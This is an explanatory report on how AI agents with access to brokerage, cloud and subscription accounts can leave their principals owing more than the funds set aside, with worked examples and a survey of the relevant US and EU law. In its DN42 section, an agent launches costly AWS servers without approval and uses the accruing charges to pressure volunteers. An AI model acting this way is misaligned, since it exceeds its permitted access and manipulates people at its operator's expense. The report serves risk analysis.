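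A closing order fills only if someone takes the other side of the trade. Robinhood's *Options trading FAQ* warns that an options order may execute only in part, or not at all, if the broker can't match it. A trading halt in the stock normally stops trading in its options too. Even when a trade is possible, buying back sold options may cost more than the liability shown in the account. Robinhood values open options at the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept. If those prices are $1 and $5 per share, five sold calls appear as a liability of $1,500, but buying them back immediately costs $2,500.

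Buyers can also exercise options after the seller has lost the chance to buy them back. Trading in most US stock options ends at 4 p.m. Eastern time, but buyers can generally give exercise instructions until 5:30, though some brokers set an earlier deadline. Suppose the agent has sold the $50 calls and the stock closes at $49.50. The calls appear worthless, so the broker has no obvious reason to buy them back. If the company announces good news at 4:30 and the stock jumps in after-hours trading, the calls' owners can still exercise, but the agent can no longer buy the calls back. Sellers also get no warning of early assignment, and usually find out after the clearing house has processed it overnight.

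Customers misunderstood such positions well before brokers let AI agents trade. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million for a range of failings. It found that the brokerage had given customers false or misleading information about how much cash and buying power they had, whether they could trade on margin, and how much certain options trades could lose. FINRA said these misstatements cost thousands of customers more than $7 million in total. An AI agent relies on the same kinds of information when it checks whether it can afford a trade.

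### Which options orders agents can place

Robinhood approves each customer for a level of options trading, based partly on their investor profile. Its examples of Level 2 trades are bought calls, bought puts and covered calls, and Level 3 adds several kinds of spread. It doesn't list uncovered calls at either level. Accounts without margin can't have Level 3, according to Robinhood's *Options investing*. Agents have fewer choices than their customers because they still can't place orders that combine several options.

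In a covered call, the seller already owns the shares. With $5,000, the agent could buy 100 shares at $48 and sell one $50 call for $200. If the stock jumps to $90, the agent delivers the shares at $50 and makes $400 in all. If the stock becomes worthless, the agent loses $4,600, so its $5,000 is enough in either case.

The instruction "sell to open" can be used to sell either a covered call or an uncovered one. Charles Schwab tells customers to be sure that they hold the necessary shares before they place a covered call. A program that checks an agent's orders therefore has to compare them with the account's holdings. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes software that rejects an order to sell a stock the account doesn't hold, and reduces an order to sell more shares than it holds. The software covers only stocks, but the same check would work for calls if it also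 counted the shares already backing earlier calls.

At the brokerage Public, an agent has the same options approval level as the customer, and orders that require a higher level fail. Public describes a switch that turns off margin for a single agent, but no similar switch for options. A customer approved for riskier options strategies may therefore be giving the agent access to them too.

| Way to owe more than the balance | Agents at Robinhood | Agents at Public |
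|---|---|---|
| Selling an uncovered call | Not among the listed strategies | Depends on the customer's approval |
| Exercise of a bought option | Possible if the broker doesn't close it | Possible if the customer can buy options |
| Assignment on one half of a spread | Agents can't order a spread as one trade | Depends on the customer's approval |

Robinhood's ban on combined orders may not rule out every spread. An agent could try to build one from two separate orders, and the result would depend on whether the broker accepted the second order.

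Robinhood promises that an agent can use only the deposited funds. That fairly describes buying an option or selling a covered call, but it is harder to reconcile with exercising an option at expiry, which can require a loan.

Public's agents skip an order when the account lacks the buying power for it, notify the customer, and try again the next time the conditions are met. This is sensible for new purchases. But if Public applies the same rule to closing orders, an agent trying to buy back an option it sold could be unable to do so while the option's price keeps rising.

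Disconnecting an agent doesn't close its open options positions and may not cancel its pending orders. Robinhood told the employees testing its in-app agent that disabling the agent would not cancel orders the brokerage had already received. A "good-til-canceled" options order can stay open at Robinhood for 90 days, so one placed by an agent could be filled weeks after the customer has stopped using the agent.

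## Cloud accounts and other services billed after use

An agent can also run up a debt without trading anything, by starting a computer in a data center and leaving it on. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure rent out servers, storage and AI models. They mostly use metered billing, charging afterward for the amount used. Many sellers of text messages, map data and search results do the same. The customer gives a card number at the start, and the provider then in effect extends credit until the next bill.

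An agent needs only a moment to start a server, and the cost then grows every hour without any further order.

### How a charge reaches the bill

Suppose the agent with the $5,000 balance starts a server. The balance is still $5,000 just after the server starts. The provider's meter records how long the server runs or, for an AI model, how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and writes. A pricing system multiplies each quantity by a price, which can depend on the region, the customer's discounts and how much the customer has already used that month. The provider then publishes the result as billing data. A budget tool compares the published total with the customer's chosen threshold and sends an alert if the total is higher, but a person or program still has to stop the server.

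The principal owes money as soon as the server runs, but can't see how much until the billing data appear. At AWS that can take up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), and AWS's budget tool uses the same delayed data. An alert that arrives at noon on Tuesday may therefore reflect what the agent had spent by noon on Monday. If an alert arrives at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 7 a.m., the server runs for another eight hours.

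Let *r* be the rate of spending in dollars an hour. Let *D* be the total delay in hours between the moment the agent's real spending reaches the budget and the moment the server stops, including the time taken by metering, pricing, publishing, alerting and stopping. Spending continues at the rate *r* throughout the delay, so

**Overshoot = *r* × *D***

The final bill is the budget plus the overshoot. If the rate changes, *r* is its average over the delay. An agent that keeps adding servers will therefore overshoot by more than an estimate based on its rate at the start of the delay.

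### A $6,531 bill in about a day

The best-known case of an agent running up a cloud bill began on May 9, 2026, on DN42, a network where hobbyists practice the techniques internet providers use to connect to each other. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) recounts how an account named JertLinc3522 introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" and asked the volunteers who run DN42 to register it. Its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The agent said its instructions barred it from writing code in the registry. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

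The owner agreed, and the agent submitted a plan to scan a block of about 2<sup>120</sup> addresses every hour, at a combined speed of 100 gigabits per second. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), one volunteer estimated that scanning even a tiny part of that block would take about a thousand years at that speed. The plan was impossible with any hardware the agent could rent. It would also have flooded participants whose connections carried between 0.1 and 1 gigabit per second.

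The agent didn't wait for the volunteers' approval. InfoQ reports that it had full access to its operator's AWS account and decided it needed five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and some functions that AWS runs on demand. The agent set all this up with a template, a file from which AWS builds a group of resources, and created duplicates of the group by applying the template repeatedly. People in the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

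While the volunteers discussed the plan, the agent reminded them that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour." It could have switched the servers off until the volunteers replied, but it used the expense to hurry them. Some of the volunteers also tried to make the agent waste tokens and AWS resources, so the agent's own choices may not account for the whole bill.

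The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30. According to InfoQ, the operator noticed the problem only when AWS charged the card. The operator then asked DN42's mailing list for donations in cryptocurrency, and argued in a message quoted on Hacker News that "since it was the agent I should have refund". The volunteers refused. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894, but a principal working out total exposure can't count on a provider to reduce the bill.

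Some details of the story may be inaccurate. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that it rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, and that outsiders can't check the records. The operator was also asking for money. One Hacker News reader couldn't tell whether the episode was real or "performance art".

The size of the bill is at least plausible. AWS's list price for an m8g.12xlarge is between $2 and $3 an hour in most regions, so five of them would cost roughly $240 to $360 a day. Most of the bill must have come from something else, such as the duplicate servers or outgoing data. AWS normally charges about 9 cents a gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes a month that a customer sends to the internet. One server sending 20 gigabits per second would send 9,000 gigabytes in an hour, which would cost about $810.

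### How far the same agent would overshoot

A bill of $6,531.30 in 24 hours averages about $272 an hour. At that rate, an agent would use up a $5,000 budget in a little over 18 hours. The final bill would then depend on how long it took to stop the servers.

| Total delay | Overshoot | Final bill | Spending at which the delay would have to begin to stay within $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $45 | $5,045 | $4,955 |
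| 12 hours | $3,266 | $8,266 | $1,734 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 | $11,531 | No level is low enough |

The last column is the budget minus the overshoot. With a 12-hour delay, an alert set at $1,734 would stop the servers just in time. With a 24-hour delay, the agent could spend $6,531 before anyone responded to its first dollar of spending, so lowering the alert level can't protect the budget. At that delay, a $5,000 budget can withstand a steady rate of at most $5,000 / 24, or about $208 an hour.

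Even a modest hourly rate can add up to a large bill if nobody notices it for months. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* describes how Amazon used Anthropic's model Claude to match author records with products in its store. The job cost $1.8 million, which was 860% over budget and implies a budget of roughly $190,000. Amazon took five months to notice. If the spending was spread evenly over those months, it came to about $490 an hour, less than twice the DN42 agent's rate. Amazon owns AWS, so lack of expertise in cloud billing was probably not the main problem.

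### What quotas can limit

Cloud quotas often limit how much of a resource an account can use at any one time, so the upper bound on the bill also depends on how long the agent uses it:

**Largest possible cost = quantity × price × time**

Suppose a provider charges 5 cents an hour for each virtual processor and lets the account run 240 at once, enough for five servers of the size the DN42 agent chose. The processors can then cost at most $12 an hour, $288 a day or $8,640 in a 30-day month. To keep the month's cost below $5,000, the principal would need a quota of 138 processors or fewer.

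The same calculation works for AI models. If an account can use a million tokens a minute at $15 per million, its largest possible bill is $900 an hour. A quota that seems reasonable for a busy application could therefore let an agent spend $5,000 in less than six hours.

The bound holds only if the quota covers everything the agent can buy. AWS applies its processor quotas separately in each region, so an account with a quota of 240 in each of ten regions could spend $120 an hour on processors. Those quotas also don't limit outgoing data, which can cost more than the servers that send it.

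The agent must also be unable to raise the quota. AWS lets programs request increases, and DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes an agent that predicts which limits a company is about to reach and requests higher ones. The design requires approval for each request and sets a hard cap on increases. Without those checks, an agent told to keep a website running would have good reason to remove the limit on its own spending.

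Cloud charges can continue after an agent's key expires. An expired key prevents the agent from starting new servers, but AWS keeps existing ones running and charges for them. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire within days, after which the agent could not have shut its servers down. At $272 an hour, servers left on for a week would cost about $46,000. A timer that shuts down each server would limit how long the charges continue.

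Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, recommends a policy that blocks expensive server types in any account used by an agent. This would have stopped the DN42 agent from launching the servers it chose. The policy doesn't limit total spending by itself, because 24 servers with two processors each can cost as much as one with 48. The principal would also need to set a low quota on the number of processors.

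### Two large bills for model calls

Bedrock is AWS's service for using AI models from several companies. AWS charges for each request to a model, so a customer can run up a Bedrock bill without any servers of its own.

Schmidt also described a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day, InfoQ reports. No agent chose to spend the money. Attackers had copied access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to call Claude. The agency's chatbot was meant to use only Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, at an expected cost of less than $100, but the keys worked for every model on Bedrock. In 2025, AWS had removed the switch for enabling models individually.

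The average rate was about $583 an hour, more than twice the DN42 agent's. An agent that holds keys like these could cause its principal the same loss by leaking them, even if it spends carefully. Keys that expire quickly and work only for the model the agent needs would reduce the risk.

The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* reports that a customer who had used Claude through Bedrock received a $30,000 invoice. The customer had promotional credits, and AWS sent no notice when they ran out. After that, the customer owed money for further use, and the invoice was the first warning. The credits reduced the bill but did not limit it, whereas a prepaid balance does limit the bill if the provider cuts off service when the balance reaches zero.

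Bedrock charges for Claude also go through AWS Marketplace, the AWS store for other companies' products. Corey Quinn, a specialist in cloud costs, told The Register that this was "unintuitive" to anyone who didn't know AWS extremely well. A customer who watched only the charges for Amazon's own services might not have seen the bill growing.

### What the cloud providers offer

AWS Budgets can send an alert or take an action that the customer has set up in advance. One action can block an account from creating new resources, but this leaves existing servers running. Another can stop particular servers, but only ones the customer named when setting it up, which excludes any the agent creates later. InfoQ adds that budget actions use delayed billing data, so a burst of spending can go on for hours before an action takes effect.

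AWS customers can find out sooner by monitoring what the agent does. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records the launch of a server or a call to a model within minutes. An alert based on that log could have warned the DN42 operator while the bill was still small. The customer has to choose which actions trigger an alert, and someone or something must respond to it. If the operator had slept through an alert for eight hours, the servers could have cost almost $2,200 in that time.

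In June AWS introduced an AI agent, FinOps Agent, that investigates unexpected costs and recommends savings. It doesn't change or stop any infrastructure, according to TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026). It gets its figures from tools including Cost Explorer, whose data can be up to a day old. The agent may help a company understand an unexpected bill, but it is unlikely to prevent one that builds up overnight.

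Microsoft has generally offered Azure customers a similar choice. Azure's cost data usually take between 8 and 24 hours to appear, and its budgets only send alerts unless the customer connects them to a program that shuts services off. Azure also has a spending limit that switches services off automatically, but Microsoft has restricted it to free trials and other subscriptions that come with credit, so pay-as-you-go customers have had to build their own cutoff.

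Google now offers spend caps for budgets, which automatically stop usage, but only for some services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes the caps, which Google released in public preview in July. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Google emails the customer at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, then blocks further use of the service without deleting any data. For AI services, the block takes effect within minutes after spending reaches the cap. Fixed fees for reserved capacity continue after the block.

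Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's models; the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, for building and running agents; and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' code on demand. The list doesn't include ordinary virtual servers, so if the DN42 agent had rented the same kind of servers from Google, these caps would not have stopped the servers.

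Google can enforce the caps quickly because it uses estimated costs instead of waiting for the final billing data. The estimates leave out discounts and credits, as Google Cloud explains, so a customer with a large discount may lose service well before the actual bill reaches the cap. Losing service early is inconvenient, but much safer than keeping it after the bill has passed the cap.

Nambi writes that a blocked service stays blocked until somebody lifts the cap, but according to the documentation, Google restores the service automatically when a new month begins. An agent with a $5,000 cap could therefore reach the cap on November 30 and spend another $5,000 on December 1. To limit a whole project's cost, a principal has to remove the agent's access before the month ends or set a lower cap.

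Google's documentation also excludes customers who buy through resellers. In late July, the Japanese reseller G-gen tested spend caps and found that the alerts arrived and the service stopped as intended, even on an account it had resold. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) still advises these customers not to rely on the caps for live systems, because Google could withdraw the caps without notice. According to G-gen, the cap blocks new requests, but work that has already started may still finish and add to the bill.

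Google has a separate cap for the Gemini API in AI Studio, its website for developers. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google warns of a delay of about 10 minutes and makes users responsible for any excess during that time. At the DN42 agent's rate of spending, the excess would be about $45. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they deleted all of their keys. At that rate, a 10-minute delay would cost $100, although some of the increase may have come from earlier usage that had not yet appeared on the bill.

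Google stops paid Gemini Enterprise usage above a customer's quota when the project reaches its monthly limit or runs out of credit, according to Google Cloud's *Configure pay-as-you-go usage above quota*. By contrast, the Bedrock customer's charges continued after the credit ran out.

| Control | What it does | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | Sends an alert or takes an action chosen in advance | Up to 24 hours for billing data |
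| Alerts based on AWS CloudTrail | Report the launch of a server or a call to a model | Minutes, plus the time to respond |
| Azure budgets | Send an alert or start the customer's own program | Usually 8 to 24 hours for cost data |
| Google Cloud spend caps (preview) | Block one service in one project | Minutes for AI services |
| Gemini API caps in AI Studio | Block one project's use of the API | About 10 minutes |

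Other limits on AI spending appeared the same summer. Torii, a software vendor, reports that on July 22 OpenAI restored hard spending limits for projects and organizations using its API, and that on August 6 AWS added cost controls to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Torii describes AWS's controls as limits on a single run, so an agent that starts 50 runs with a limit of $200 each could still spend $10,000.

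### Servers that keep running after the agent stops

Many of the new caps apply to model calls, which are only part of what an agent can buy. The model provider bills for tokens, and the cloud provider bills separately for server hours and outgoing data. An agent might start five large servers with a few hundred tokens, which cost less than a cent. The servers then keep adding to the cloud bill without using any more tokens.

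*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* recommends, among other precautions, a setting that stops Anthropic's coding agent after it has spent a chosen amount. That setting limits only the cost of calls to the model. If an agent with a $5 limit spent $1 on tokens while setting up servers that cost $272 an hour, the limit would not stop it.

Reaching the cap on model calls could even make things worse. An agent that planned to shut down its servers after finishing its task may be stopped before it can do so. The servers would then continue to add charges, and the only program keeping track of them would no longer be working. A principal who caps an agent's model calls therefore needs a separate way to shut down whatever the agent has started.

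The same problem arises if the principal turns the agent off. The DN42 operator planned to replace the agent with a smaller one that had a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. At 9 cents a gigabyte, that speed would limit the cost of outgoing data to about $4 an hour. But limits on a new agent don't affect servers the old one left running, which have to be shut down separately.

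### Why a declined card leaves the bill unpaid

Suppose the agent with the $5,000 balance and the $5,000 payment cap had received the DN42 bill. AWS would try to charge $6,531.30, and the cap would block the payment. As with a blocked invoice, the principal would still owe the full amount, and $1,531.30 would remain even if the whole balance went toward it.

A card limit can alert the principal to the problem, but only once the provider tries to collect. The provider can then try the card again, suspend the account or pursue the debt. Until it suspends the account, the servers may keep running and adding to the bill. Canceling the card doesn't stop them, so the principal has to check every region where the agent could have started servers and shut down any that are running.

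## Subscriptions and minimum-term commitments

Under a contract with a minimum term, the principal owes the full price from the start, even if the first payment is small or nothing is due upfront. Using the service less doesn't reduce the amount owed, whereas a server left running adds to the bill every hour only until someone stops it.

### Four plans at $400 a month

Suppose an agent is choosing among four plans for a service that costs $400 a month.

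| Plan | First payment | Total owed | Cost of leaving after one monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, cancel at any time | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Annual, paid monthly | $400 | $4,800 | $4,400, or the exit fee if lower |
| Free for a month, then monthly | $0 | $0 during the trial, $400 once it ends | $0 |
| Three years, nothing due at signing | $0 | $14,400 | $14,000, or the exit fee if lower |

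The monthly and annual plans both begin with a $400 payment, but the annual plan commits the buyer to $4,800. A program that checks only payments can't distinguish the two plans at that point.

An exit fee can cost less than paying the rest of an annual plan, but customers don't always know about it. In 2024 the US government sued Adobe over its "annual, paid monthly" plan, alleging that Adobe hid a fee of half the remaining payments for customers who left in their first year. On a $400-a-month plan, a customer who left after one payment would owe $2,200.

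A free trial can become a paid subscription if nobody cancels it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, describes how sellers collect payment details at the start of a trial and treat the customer's silence as permission to charge when it ends. The subscription can then renew at a much higher price. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in January 2026 that the website JustAnswer advertised access for $1 to $5 and then charged up to $125 a month. If a trial turns into an annual plan, the principal's debt can go from nothing to $4,800 without the agent doing anything.

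Card networks require merchants to warn customers before the first charge after a trial. Visa requires them to send a receipt, even when the trial is free, and a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge, according to Rijo. Mastercard requires notice three to seven days before the charge. But if the agent signed up with an email address that nobody else reads and has since finished its task, nobody will see the warning.

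The data apps that Robinhood announced for its in-app agents in September are a small example. Each is free for a month and then costs between $5 and $30 a month. Robinhood describes the customer, not the agent, as the subscriber. The nine apps with announced prices total $103 a month, or $1,236 a year, so an agent with $5,000 would have to earn almost 25% a year to pay for all nine. The possible debt is much smaller if customers can cancel monthly, because someone who forgets to cancel any of the nine trials would owe $103 before the next chance to cancel.

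### The day a contract renews

Many annual contracts renew for another year unless the customer gives notice by a deadline. Suppose the annual plan requires 60 days' notice. When the deadline arrives, the customer has made ten payments and owes two more, or $800. If nobody gives notice, the customer owes another 12 payments, which brings the total to $5,600. No money leaves the balance that day, and the agent may have finished its work months earlier.

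Declining the first payment of the new contract year wouldn't end the commitment, because the notice deadline passed two months earlier. A program that tracks an agent's commitments needs to record the notice deadline as well as the price, and keep running until the contract ends.

### Capacity reserved for 36 months

Cloud providers offer lower prices to customers who promise to pay for one or three years. Suppose the agent with the $5,000 balance reserves computing capacity for 36 months at $400 a month, with nothing due at signing. The principal now owes $14,400, nearly three times the balance.

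The $5,000 payment cap doesn't stop the purchase, because no payment is due when the agent signs up. It then allows 12 monthly payments of $400, which total $4,800. The cap blocks the 13th payment, which would bring the total to $5,200, but the agent made the commitment a year earlier and the principal still owes $9,600.

The price shown at purchase may look smaller than $400. AWS counts three years as 1,095 days, or 26,280 hours, so $14,400 over that term is about 55 cents an hour.

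An agent could have a good reason to reserve capacity. According to Google Cloud's *Committed use discounts (CUDs) for Compute Engine*, customers who commit to a minimum hourly spend for three years get 46% off most general-purpose servers. At that discount, $400 a month pays for capacity that would otherwise cost about $741. If the principal uses all of it for 36 months, the reservation saves about $12,300. If the project ends after six months, the principal still pays the full $14,400, whereas six months without a reservation would have cost about $4,400. The reservation breaks even after a little under 20 months of full use.

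An agent told to cut the monthly cloud bill could easily sign up for a discounted minimum term that outlasts the project, because the saving appears on the next bill and the loss only when the project ends.

### How an agent can buy a reservation

An AWS reservation is a discount on servers that the customer runs separately, according to AWS's *Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 overview*. The customer can pay all or part of the price at the start, or choose "No Upfront" and accept a contractual obligation to pay monthly for the entire term. AWS charges for every hour of the term even if the customer runs no servers.

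AWS requires a successful billing history before it sells a No Upfront reservation, and Google Cloud doesn't offer commitments to projects that have never paid a bill. These rules might stop an agent that opens a new account, but not one that uses its principal's established account, because the provider is relying on the principal's billing history.

A program can buy a reservation with two commands, according to AWS's *Buy Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2*. The first finds the available offers, and the second selects one and sets the quantity. AWS completes the purchase immediately by default. It won't charge more than it quoted, but an agent can still order too many. If the agent entered 10 instead of 1, the $14,400 commitment would become $144,000.

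The agent can also schedule a purchase up to three years ahead. AWS completes it on the chosen date using the account's default payment method, so disconnecting the agent doesn't stop the purchase. Someone has to find it and cancel it before that date.

Google Cloud also sells most of its commitments through a website, a command-line tool and an API. Customers can turn on automatic renewal, which by default starts a new term of one or three years each time the old one ends. A customer who forgot to turn it off before the 36 months ended would owe another $14,400 at the same price.

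The DN42 agent could have reserved its five servers for three years to save money, if its operator's billing history had allowed it. Even at half the servers' combined list price of at least $240 a day, the commitment would have come to about $131,000, or 20 times the actual bill. AWS customers can give an agent permission to start servers without letting it buy reservations.

### Returning or reselling a reservation

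AWS doesn't let customers cancel a reservation, but they can sometimes sell it to another customer. The buyer takes over the remaining monthly charges, and the seller may also ask for an upfront price, which can be zero. If the principal sold the $400-a-month reservation after three months, it would have paid $1,200 and the buyer would take on the other $13,200.

AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace* lists the conditions for reselling a reservation. The reservation must have been active for at least 30 days, have at least a month left, and be the "Standard" type, not the more flexible "Convertible" type. The seller needs a bank account with a US address, and only the AWS account's root user, who has complete control of it, can register to sell. AWS keeps 12% of any upfront price and limits each account to $50,000 of sales over its lifetime.

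Even a seller who meets all these conditions has to find a buyer, and owes the monthly charges until then. If AWS introduces a faster or cheaper server, demand for the old type may disappear. The principal should therefore count the full $14,400 as exposure and treat a resale as a possible recovery.

AWS now recommends Savings Plans, in which the customer commits to spending a certain amount per hour. Customers can also use software to buy them, and most types offer one- or three-year terms and a No Upfront option, according to AWS's *Savings Plans FAQs*. Customers can't sell a Savings Plan on the reservation marketplace, but AWS allows returns for a short time.

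According to AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan*, a customer can return a plan only within seven days of purchase, in the same calendar month, and if the hourly commitment is $100 or less. AWS also limits the number of returns. A three-year plan at $100 an hour is a commitment of about $2.6 million, so customers can reverse some very large mistaken purchases. But if an agent buys a plan at 6 p.m. UTC on the last day of the month, its principal has only six hours to notice and return it.

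Google's terms are stricter. Google Cloud doesn't let customers cancel either of its main types of commitment, and its overview mentions no way to resell them. A commitment to particular servers begins at midnight Pacific time after the purchase, but the customer can't cancel it even before then. The principal may still get some value from the commitment, because Google can apply the discount to eligible servers in the principal's other projects.

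### Fees that continue after a spend cap

When a Google spend cap blocks a service, fees for committed use discounts and reserved AI capacity "will continue to bill at their flat contractual rate," Nambi writes.

According to Google Cloud, usage covered by a commitment still counts toward the cap, so a cap can prevent the principal from using what it has paid for. Suppose the $400 monthly commitment applies only to an agent's work on Cloud Run, and the agent reaches the cap on the tenth day of a 30-day month. Google blocks the service for the other 20 days, and the principal pays about $267 for capacity it can't use. If the company runs other eligible services, they can use the commitment.

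Google's caps also exclude subscriptions such as those for Gemini Enterprise, so an agent won't reach a cap by buying 50 of them for a team.

### Why closing the card isn't enough

A virtual card is a card number that a principal can create for one agent or one seller and close at any time. Closing it makes the seller's next charge fail, and what happens after that depends on the contract.

If the customer can cancel monthly, the seller often ends the service and writes off the last month, although under some terms the subscription continues until the customer formally cancels. With an annual plan, the seller can stop the service and still claim the remaining payments. Some contracts contain an acceleration clause, which makes the entire remaining balance due after a missed payment. If the 36-month contract had one, the blocked 13th payment could make the remaining $9,600 due immediately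 instead of over two years.

Closing an account may not end the debt. AWS continues to invoice customers for reservations and Savings Plans until the terms expire, even after they close their accounts. AWS also warns that subscriptions bought from other companies through AWS Marketplace don't end automatically, so the customer has to cancel them separately.

### US rules on renewal and cancellation

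Even if the agent could bind its principal to the plan, consumer law may free the principal from it. The main federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. It requires a seller to disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. It doesn't give customers a general right to leave a fixed term that the seller properly disclosed.

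In 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC restored the earlier version in February 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026). That version, from 1973, covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses, as the old book clubs did. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover automatic renewals or free trials.

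The FTC asked for comments on a replacement in March 2026 but doesn't appear to have proposed one since. State and local laws fill part of the gap. More than 30 states have their own automatic renewal laws, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026). Bode's *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* (2026) reports that New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July.

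Most of these laws protect consumers, so they may not cover a company whose agent signs up for business software. Exceptions include Wisconsin's law on the automatic renewal of some business contracts. The FTC has not yet decided whether a new rule should cover sales between businesses, and Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that companies raise the point in their comments.

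### EU rules on withdrawal and renewal

Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. If they asked for a service to start immediately, they pay for the part they received. A consumer who withdrew from the $400 plan after ten days would owe about $133, and nothing for the rest of the term. Since June 19, 2026, EU law has required sellers to provide an online withdrawal function, in effect a button, for contracts that consumers make through a website or app.

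The 14-day right of withdrawal can expire before a free trial ends. In a 2023 case about the learning platform Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a consumer has only one right of withdrawal, starting with the trial, if the seller clearly stated the price that would follow. With a 30-day trial, that right expires more than two weeks before the first charge. If the seller didn't state the price clearly, the consumer gets a second right of withdrawal when the paid period begins.

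The EU has no single rule on how consumer contracts may renew. Its law on unfair terms allows courts to reject a renewal clause if the deadline for opting out is unreasonably early. Some countries have stricter rules. In Germany, a consumer subscription can generally renew only for an indefinite period, and the customer can then cancel with a month's notice. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may add rules on subscriptions.

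These rights cover only people acting outside their trade or profession, such as a hobbyist whose agent reserves a server. Companies that buy cloud services have some protection under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and lets business customers switch providers on no more than two months' notice. But the Act doesn't ban early-termination penalties, so a company leaving the 36-month contract might owe $800 for the notice period plus a penalty equal to much of what it hoped to save.

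## When a contract made by an agent binds its principal

The principal owes money under an annual plan or a reservation only if the law treats the agent's acceptance as the principal's own, which it usually does. Lawyers once doubted that two computers could make a contract, because each side has to intend one and software has no intentions. US legislators settled around 2000 that computers can, but left open when an agent's agreement binds a principal who had told it not to agree.

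### How software can form a contract

Nearly every US state has enacted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers contracts between a program and a person, such as an order placed on a website while nobody at the shop is awake. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine".

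UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its comments describe it as a tool of the person using it. The drafters had simple systems in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that sends orders to a supplier's computer within preset limits. They also thought programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

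The Act removes only the objection that no human was involved in making the contract. It applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. Ordinary law still determines the contract's terms.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code) has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is legally attributable.

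The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers countries a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. It protects a contract from challenge "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in making it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

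UNCITRAL's guide suggests identifying the user by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that rents an agent from a software firm and uses it to make purchases would therefore normally count as the user. The Model Law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

### Actual and apparent authority

When a human employee signs a contract, courts ask whether the employee had authority to sign it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, describes two main kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something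 the principal communicated.

A principal can forbid a purchase and still have to pay for it if the agent had apparent authority to make it. The Utah Supreme Court (2021) ruled that a firm had acted with apparent authority from the insurer Pacific Life, which had appointed it to solicit and obtain applications for its products.

The other party's belief that an agent has authority can bind the principal only if the principal did something to cause that belief. In the New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park, and the park relied on a waiver that a third party had signed on the parent's behalf. The court wouldn't enforce the waiver on the evidence before it. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged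 agent".

### A private limit of $5,000

Suppose a small company tells its agent to commit no more than $5,000. The agent misreads the instruction and orders $12,000 of office equipment. The payment cap doesn't block the order because payment is due after delivery. The seller doesn't know about the limit.

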